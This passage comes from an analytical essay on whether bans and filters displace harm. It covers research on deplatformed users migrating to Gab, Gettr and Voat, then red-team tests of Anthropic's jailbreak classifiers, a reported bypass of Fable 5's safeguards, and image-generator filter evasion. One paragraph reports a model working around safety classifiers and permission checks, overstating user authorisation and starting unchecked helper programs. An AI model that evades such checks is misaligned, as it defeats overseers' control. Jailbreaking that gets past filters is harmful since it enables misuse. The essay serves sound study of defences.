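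The suspensions may not have caused most of that increase. The period included a US presidential election and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Gab users whom Twitter hadn't suspended also became more hateful. Their scores rose by 0.30 points over 90 days, compared with 0.45 for the suspended users. The difference of 0.15 points, about 6%, is not statistically significant. When Mitts compared suspended users only with people whose earlier Gab posts had been similarly hateful, the difference was clear after 30 days (0.45 points, or 17%) but had weakened to 0.30 points by 90 days. The classifiers also treated some ordinary political hashtags, such as #maga, as signs of white supremacy, so part of the rise could be more talk about politics.

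Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, studied verified accounts on Gettr between July 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 454 belonged to people whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 to people who still used it. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others.

The users who still had Twitter accounts posted mostly on Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day, so this fivefold gap doesn't mean that a ban makes people five times as active. The banned users seem to have replaced much of their Twitter activity with Gettr, without becoming more active than similar people were on Twitter. They also stayed on Gettr, while many ordinary users gradually left. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined in January 2022 and left ten days later after criticising it.

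On Gettr, banned users' posts were about as toxic as those of users who had not been banned, with median Perspective scores of 0.05 and 0.04. Toxicity barely changed the longer people used the site. Users with accounts on both platforms were more toxic on Twitter (0.09), especially when they addressed political opponents. Few of those opponents were on Gettr, which may be why posts there were less toxic.

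Mekacher and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Gab, which found that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic there. They suggest that the effect depends on the destination. The methods also differ. The Gettr study covers only verified accounts, many belonging to public figures with a reputation to protect, and has no posts from before the bans, so it could have missed a rise in toxicity when these people moved.

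### Where audiences went after January 2021

Twitter banned Donald Trump two days after the attack on the Capitol and removed tens of thousands of other accounts. By then, according to Mitts, traffic to Gab and similar sites had grown by more than 600%, though traffic to Gab later declined. This growth could have come from the banned users or from the much larger number of people who used to read them.

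*Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) examined the second group, using the web browsing records of 12,400 US Twitter users. Their Twitter use didn't drop immediately after Trump's ban, but it declined slightly over time. Their visits to alternative sites rose immediately, then gradually fell back. These sites included social networks such as Gab, the video site BitChute, and news sites such as Breitbart.

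People who often read right-leaning news turned to alternative social networks, especially the heaviest readers. Readers of left-leaning news immediately used Twitter more. The people who tried new sites generally didn't give up Twitter, so a surge of new accounts on Gab is poor evidence of an exodus from Twitter. The timing also makes it hard to isolate the ban's effect, since the attack itself gave people reasons to look for political news and argument.

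Other research, such as *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), suggests that banned figures usually lose attention overall. Mitts gives the example of Britain First, a far-right group that had over 1.8 million followers on Facebook when the company banned it in 2018. The group moved to Gab and Telegram but attracted fewer followers there.

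Closing an alternative site may achieve less than banning a community from a mainstream one. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network popular with Trump supporters, but Parler's users didn't reduce their overall use of fringe platforms. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research finding that when Voat shut down at the end of 2020, roughly half of its users interested in the QAnon conspiracy theory moved to a similar site called Poal. People already banned from several platforms have practice in moving and less to lose by moving again.

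### What happened to Voat

The communities Reddit banned were generally more toxic after they regrouped on Voat, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023). But Voat also had forums for jokes, video games and technology, whose users hadn't necessarily come for extremism.

*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six of these general forums from Voat's launch to its closure. The number of regular users peaked at 11,267 just after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, then settled at 2,000–3,000. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 and then levelled off. Toxicity more than doubled in Voat's forum for jokes but stayed flat in Reddit's.

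Few newcomers to Voat became central figures, and in most months fewer than 5% had as many connections as the top tenth of existing users. Tomašević and colleagues argue that the newcomers changed the forums through their numbers, talking mainly to each other until their habits became normal. A small fraction of Reddit's users could easily have this effect, since r/funny alone had about 250,000 active users a month, while Voat's version of the forum had 43,000 users in its entire history.

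The researchers call their results descriptive, not causal, because they couldn't identify who had come from Reddit. They counted anyone who first posted after a given ban as a newcomer, including people who had never visited a banned forum. Toxicity also rose gradually, without a clear break at any of the four bans they studied. The number of long-standing users who remained active fell from about 800 to 200, so average toxicity could have risen partly because milder people left. A site that advertised having no rules might have attracted more abusive users even if Reddit had banned nobody.

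*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), another study of Voat, found that after Reddit acts against a community, talk of migration does not always match actual activity on Voat. What people say about moving is therefore not a good substitute for tracking them.

### Comparing the results

The table sets the main results side by side. "Audience" includes the number of people posting where no study counted readers.

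| Ban and study | Volume | Audience | Intensity | Effect on the receiving platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums, 2015, members who stayed (Chandrasekharan and colleagues) | Similar to comparison group | Not measured | Hateful words down 59–91% | No significant rise in hateful words in other Reddit forums |
| Reddit forums, 2020, members who stayed (Di Lizia and Shevchenko) | Committed members' comments up 5–10% elsewhere on Reddit | Not measured | About 20% fewer slurs | No lasting regrouping on Reddit |
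| r/The_Donald to its own site (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Posts down 54% at first, 10% over four months | Active users down 63% at first | Toxicity up 32–42% | New site |
| r/Incels to its own site (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Posts down 55% at first, up 15% over four months | Active users down 81% at first | No clear change in toxicity | New site |
| Twitter suspensions, users on Gab (Mitts) | Not measured | Not measured | Hate index up 6–17% after 90 days | Not measured |
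| Twitter bans, users on Gettr (Mekacher and colleagues) | 53% active daily, against 10% of those still on Twitter | Similar for both groups | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Trump's Twitter ban, ordinary users (Wei and Yang) | Not measured | Twitter use down slightly over time | Not measured | Visits to alternative sites rose, then tapered |
| Reddit bans, general forums on Voat (Tomašević and colleagues) | Surge in users, then decline | Not measured | Not measured for movers alone | Average toxicity doubled, cause uncertain |

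Bans don't always just move harm elsewhere. The people who stayed on Reddit didn't rebuild the banned forums, and far fewer people posted on the new sites than in the old forums. But a committed minority can keep producing a lot of material after a ban, and in some cases it becomes more hostile.

In the earlier formula, the net reduction depends heavily on the size of the audience. Reddit's action stopped the whole of r/The_Donald, so *b* is 1. Over four months the new site had 90% as many posts, so *r* is 0.9. Nobody measured how many people read each post, but if readership fell as much as the number of people posting, *a* is 0.48. The net reduction is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.48, or 57%. If each view did 42% more harm, matching the rise in toxicity, the reduction would be 39%. The benefit would disappear if each view did about 2.3 times as much harm as before.

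For r/Incels, the same method gives a reduction of 86%, because few people followed the forum to its new site. Both figures could be far off, because a website can have many silent readers for each person who posts, and the most dangerous readers may be the most likely to follow.

### Outcomes that almost no study measures

Almost all of this research counts words and accounts, but the main worry about these communities is that members might harm other people or themselves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues write that it is unclear whether halving a community's posts would be a good outcome if each user became 10% more toxic. None of these studies provides the evidence needed to answer that, which is how online hostility leads to harassment or violence. Mekacher and colleagues found that Portuguese-language activity on Gettr rose in the weeks before the January 2023 riots in Brasília, but this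 doesn't show that Twitter's bans contributed to the riots.

Averages are an especially poor guide to the risk of rare violence. *The Great Ban* (2024) reviews earlier work on Twitter's bans of several abusive influencers. Their supporters became less active and less toxic overall, but a fraction of them became much more active and toxic. The average could fall even if one of those few people went on to attack someone.

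The other large gap in the evidence is private channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that moved to public websites, and note that studying a scattered set of private Telegram groups would have raised further technical and ethical problems. The best-documented moves are therefore the easiest to observe. If a banned community moved into private chats, the ban could look like a complete success in the data. Its members might be harder for police and researchers to find, but the community would also be harder for newcomers to find, which could reduce recruitment. Without data from inside such groups, researchers can't tell which effect is larger.

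### Why bans are only indirect evidence about word filters

Reddit closed communities, and Twitter removed users' accounts. A word filter blocks a single post but leaves the community and the account in place. These measures put very different pressure on users to move elsewhere.

Rewording a blocked post is easier than moving to another site after a ban, because the user can respell a word in seconds and still reach the same followers, without having to persuade them to move. In the formula, *a* is close to 1 for a reworded post, as long as readers understand it, but may be much lower for a post on a small new site. The share of a filter's benefit lost to rewording could therefore be larger than the share of a ban's benefit lost to migration. Most members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels didn't follow them to new sites, but that finding doesn't show that evasion would be similarly limited among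 users who can stay where they are.

Unlike a filter, a ban also breaks up the group in which members learn which words to use. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's results suggest that people speak differently elsewhere once such a group has gone. But losing an account or a community may cause more resentment than losing a post. Mitts suggests that suspended people might become more extreme partly because they feel unfairly treated.

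Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content was closer to a filter, because it applied to a kind of post and not to particular people. The site lost traffic and users, according to research that Wei and Yang cite. Code words could not replace the pictures, so people who wanted the pictures had a reason to go elsewhere. Filtering is probably most likely to cause migration when code words can't replace the blocked content.

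## Filters on AI systems and how far the comparison holds

A dealer who respells the name of a drug needs buyers to recognize the new spelling, whereas a disguised question to a chatbot only has to work on the chatbot. Developers test their filters by paying people to get such requests past them. These tests are closer to real evasion than most moderation research, because the testers see what the filter blocks and try again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results since 2025, nearly all about its own products.

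### Anthropic's first filters

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that an AI system gives an answer its developer meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work on only one or two questions. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. This makes it more dangerous, because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters to stop universal jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution" of rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate example requests and answers for each rule. They translated and reworded the examples, added known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates how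 likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples, whereas a platform usually has to wait for people to find and label real violations.

For the first test, the researchers invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. At full detail, the best report contained five. But the prototype they were testing also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict to use.

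Sharma and colleagues tested how much the filters contributed by replaying a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%. Even this figure is low, probably because many testers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Training the model to refuse lowered the share to 14%. Adding the classifier that checks requests lowered it to 2%, and adding the one that checks answers lowered it to 0.5%.

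An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much less strict. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a filtered version of Claude online for a week and let the public try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

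A filter could last longer in normal use than those five days suggest, because Anthropic changed nothing during the demonstration and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could find that out only by trying to follow the instructions. But some attackers have more to gain than the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, so a filter could also fail sooner.

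The earlier test also revealed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (perhaps 100 words) after the filter had flagged an answer. A better classifier would not have fixed this fault, as was also true of Meta's two wrongly removed posts about eating disorders.

### Checking the request and the answer together

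The first filters judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss harmful answers that looked harmless without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the request check with a classifier that reads both. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that the lighter one flagged. They note that OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, but its first stage checks only whether the subject is a dangerous one, such as biology.

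In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers a model produces internally as it writes. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for one of Anthropic's larger models.

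The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Ordinary requests refused | Filter's computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Request and answer checked separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
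| Checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Checked together, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that protection improved. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together allowed eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. That is somewhat stronger evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps, although the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

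Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the reward programme found none for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So even if a few hundred freelance testers find no universal jailbreak, a better-equipped group might still find one.

Anthropic describes the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or about 500 per million requests, as an 87% drop from the original filters' 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter ran in the background on real traffic, and it includes any requests the filter was right to flag. By any of these measures, over-blocking was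 rare.

### Fable 5 and the bypass of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. The two are the same model with different filters. Fable 5's filters cover requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When the filters detect one of these, an older and weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch.

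Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed soon after the launch to have broken the safeguards, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

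Fable 5's filters interrupted far more people than the earlier ones. They triggered in just under 5% of sessions, whereas the weapons filter triggered on 0.05% of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. Anthropic said it had set them cautiously so it could release the model sooner.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

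The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault's news report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), gives the same figure. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% applies to one technique that the developer had already studied, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Perspective also failed on new edits after it had learned the old ones.

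Anthropic regards the extra false alarms as part of a deliberate safety margin. In a later explanation of the filters, it sorts security work into four categories, from clearly criminal to clearly harmless, and says that it still blocks a large share of the second-safest category. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold then reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. In the company's view, the Amazon case was a breach of this margin. The margin also hinders programmers and security staff who have legitimate work to do.

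Some of the over-blocking was temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms should benefit most. This is a large improvement in two months, as long as the new filter doesn't miss dangerous requests more often.

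### Reworded requests to image generators

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members reworded requests to get them past the filter on Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Microsoft said it couldn't confirm that Designer had produced the pictures, but it tightened the filter within days. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Existing copies stayed on people's accounts, much as they do when a platform blocks a hashtag. The episode doesn't show how many of the group's members switched to another generator.

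Users of Grok, an image generator and chatbot built into X, often did not need to reword their requests. From late December 2025 they publicly asked it to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or partly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits found that it still often produced such images.

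Only the Designer case is good evidence about evasion, because Grok's failure had more to do with what the company chose to allow. In both cases, unlike in the weapons tests, a single picture can do its full harm as soon as someone shares it, which makes filtering harder. But filtering should be easier in one respect, because the finished picture has to show what the user wanted, however they worded the request, and software can examine it before delivery. That works well for nudity, but software can't determine from the picture alone whether it shows a real person who never agreed to it.

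### A disguise the model has to understand

Algospeak works when people understand a post better than the software that checks it. With an AI system, both the reader and the checker are software, and they may be closely related models. A disguised request has to get past the checker and still make sense to the reader, which leaves less room for evasion than on social media. Some room remains because developers usually save money by making the filter smaller than the model it protects. A probe reduces it further by reading the protected model's internal activity, so it may detect a disguised request that the model has understood.

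Disguising a request also makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two jailbreaks that had worked against the older filters and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered only 32.3% correctly under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first jailbreak left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing and the second left it with about half.

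This resembles the trade-off between evasion and comprehension that Fillies and colleagues modelled for disguised posts. The difference between the two jailbreaks matters more than either score, because if one disguise reduces performance much less than another, attackers can look for a third that reduces it even less. More capable models will probably also lose less performance under the same disguise.

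AI developers have a further advantage because they can inspect the answer. A platform usually has only the post, and if the post is ambiguous it has to guess what the author meant. A chatbot's developer can let an ambiguous request through and check what the model writes. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, checking answers as well as requests cut the rate of successful evasion from 2% to 0.5%. An answer detailed enough to help someone build a weapon is also likely to contain material a classifier can recognise, unless the answer is disguised too. In that case, the user has to decode it correctly without being an expert.

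### When one success is enough

Social media platforms tolerate a steady rate of failure. Bluesky, for example, kept operating even though its system missed most violations. An AI developer can't accept failures as readily when people seek help with weapons that could kill thousands, because a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts may still let through one that leads to an attack.

How much this weakens the case for filters depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of a project with many sequential steps, each requiring a detailed answer. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of success at each step. The chance of completing ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For three steps, it is 22%.

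The researchers call this an illustration, and its assumptions favour the filter. Someone who fails at one step can try again, look in a textbook or ask an expert. The steps also aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. A universal jailbreak removes most of the protection at once, which is why the tests concentrate on it. Other kinds of misuse, such as making a fake nude picture, take only one step, so the filter doesn't gain the added protection of having several chances to stop the user.

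Jailbreaks can also spread. Someone can copy one from a website in a few seconds, even though the first person to find it may have needed hundreds of hours, just as social media users can easily reuse a new spelling once they know it. The severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners scores a jailbreak partly on how easily others could obtain the method, so one that a tester reports in confidence gets a lower score than the same one on a public forum. The scale also covers how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how much effort an attack would still need.

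### What a developer knows about its users

Private conversations with a chatbot lack many of the behavioural signals that platforms came to rely on. Forum AI concludes that AI developers therefore have to depend much more on the content itself.

According to the same article, developers can still look for patterns across a user's account. Failed attempts are especially useful for this. If 4.4% of attempts succeed, as in the automated test of the first filters, someone choosing attempts at random would need about 23 on average, and the developer would have seen about 22 failures by then. A person who asks about nerve agents 22 times in slightly different words is easier to notice than any one of those requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

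As on TikTok, account history has limits, because a banned user can open another account and a careful one can spread attempts over several. Under the export controls, Anthropic had to shut out every user because it couldn't tell which of them were foreign, so it evidently knew little at that time about who many of its users were. Checking identities would make account penalties more effective, but it would also force millions of people with harmless questions to identify themselves. Keeping their conversations for longer would also reduce their privacy.

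With AI systems, the model itself can also evade a filter, a problem social media moderation never faced in this form. Models now carry out long tasks on their own, and a filter can get in the way. In a September 2026 system card, or safety report, Anthropic says its internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with some in which the model started helper programs without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The user in such cases may not have wanted to evade anything, so suspending their account would not solve the problem.

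### Moving to open-weight models

A person blocked by one filter can switch to a different AI system. Open-weight models are the hardest alternatives to control, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and remove much of its safety training. By December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading public models from American companies.

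The earlier formula for net reduction, *b* × (1 − *r* × *a*), also works here if *a* stands for how useful the alternative is compared with the filtered model. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and 60% of the people it blocks turn to an open-weight model that is half as useful for their purpose. The net reduction is 0.95 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 66.5%. Once the open-weight model is as useful as the filtered one, *a* is 1 and the net reduction falls to 38%, even though the filter still blocks 95% of dangerous requests.

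The bypass Amazon reported is an example of a high *a*. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. The tested models included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has released the weights of earlier Kimi models. An attacker who wanted only that demonstration would have lost almost nothing by switching to another model. The new classifier therefore prevented very little harm in this case, while giving programmers more false alarms. It may have been more useful for reassuring the government.

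At the other extreme, some tasks are possible only with the strongest models. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If no open-weight model offers similar help, a blocked attacker has no equally good alternative, and a filter on the strongest model can prevent a lot of harm. Fable 5 partly manages displacement by giving blocked users an answer from Opus 4.8. Someone with a legitimate question then has less reason to leave, and someone with a dangerous one gets only what a weaker model can offer.

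This advantage is temporary, as Anthropic's severity scale illustrates with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A filter on a leading model thus gains roughly as much time as open-weight models need to catch up. That time is valuable if, for instance, software companies with access to Mythos 5 use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

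The share of blocked people who switch, *r*, is unknown. Researchers could follow Reddit users to Voat by their usernames, but someone who downloads a model leaves no public link to the account that a filter blocked. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, though people can rent it. Casual users will probably give up or rephrase their requests. As with the banned forums, the most committed people are the most likely to make the effort to switch, and when the filter covers weapons, they are also the most important people to stop.

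### The case that old problems are returning

Some people who worked on platform safety think AI developers are repeating the platforms' history instead of learning from it. Vykhrest (2025) argues this in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, drawing on experience at TikTok and the Council of Europe. Platforms took years to work together on extremist material, and governments passed blunt laws in the meantime. AI is spreading faster, so there is less time to learn. Vykhrest recommends putting subject experts inside safety teams, designing for safety from the start, publishing failures, preparing for unforeseen harms, and involving the people a system might hurt.

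The events of June 2026 fit part of this account. A bypass became known, the government responded with an order that cut off every user, and the developer added a filter that blocked more legitimate work. Platforms have gone through similar cycles of public alarm and hurried restrictions. But AI developers have been more cooperative and open than platforms in some respects. Anthropic was drafting a common severity scale with its competitors within three weeks of the order. It has also published how many hours testers needed to defeat its filters and reported the universal jailbreak they found, while platforms publish little comparable information.

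Vykhrest mentions jailbreaks only in passing, as one of several current harms, and doesn't argue that AI filters will fail as keyword lists did. The article is about how companies organise safety work. Following its five recommendations is neither necessary nor sufficient for building a filter that stops determined users.

Forum AI argues that developers should put most of their effort into training models to behave well, and that if filters on answers are stopping most of the problems, something went wrong earlier. The weapons tests don't support this as a general rule. Safety training cut successful attacks only from 16% to 14%, and filters accounted for nearly all of the remaining reduction. The tests used models from 2024, though, and training may have improved since. Forum AI also sells evaluations used in training, so it has a commercial interest in that stage. Its advice makes more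 sense for subjects such as politics or mental health, where the aim is a good answer and there is no clearly forbidden content for a filter to find.

### The case that filters raise the cost enough

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a more modest claim than saying that filters work, and the tests are directly relevant to it.

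The evidence supports the claim best for weapons. Participants in the 2025 demonstration needed a total of about 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak, and testers of the newer design found none in 1,736 hours. Ordinary users hardly noticed that filter, because few of them ask about nerve agents. In this respect, a weapons filter is like a system that matches known abuse images, although it has to recognise an idea in any wording rather than a particular file.

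For some attackers, however, the effort required is still small. The one high-risk jailbreak of the newest weapons filter took its finder 30 hours. That would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a government, and experts with automated tools had already found universal jailbreaks for the previous version. The 3,700-hour total also includes the work of hundreds of people, most of whom found nothing useful, so it overstates the time a skilled person would need.

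The claim is weaker for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A program's owner and a thief may send identical requests to find its flaws. Moderators had the same difficulty with posts about eating disorders. Analysing the text more accurately will not settle such cases. Developers can instead check who is asking, as Anthropic does when it gives approved organisations access to Mythos 5, but this excludes independent researchers and small companies without approval.

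Using several layers of filtering helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, so together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. Jian and colleagues' test of moderation models supports the same conclusion. But attackers who can test the complete system will look for requests that get past all its layers at once.

The benefit of frequent updates depends on how quickly the developer learns of a jailbreak. Suppose attackers always need five days to find a universal jailbreak, as in the demonstration. If the developer notices and blocks it within one day, the filter is intact for five days out of every six. If that takes 18 days, which is how long the export order lasted, the filter is intact less than a quarter of the time. Those 18 days included negotiations with the government, and a developer could act faster in an emergency.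 Anthropic plans to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

Someone who means to use a jailbreak won't report it, though. The published tests measure how long people take to find a jailbreak, but Anthropic's argument also depends on the company noticing when someone is using one. Anthropic could test this by giving a working jailbreak to a few trusted testers, having them use it from ordinary accounts among normal traffic, and recording how many harmful answers they get before its staff step in.
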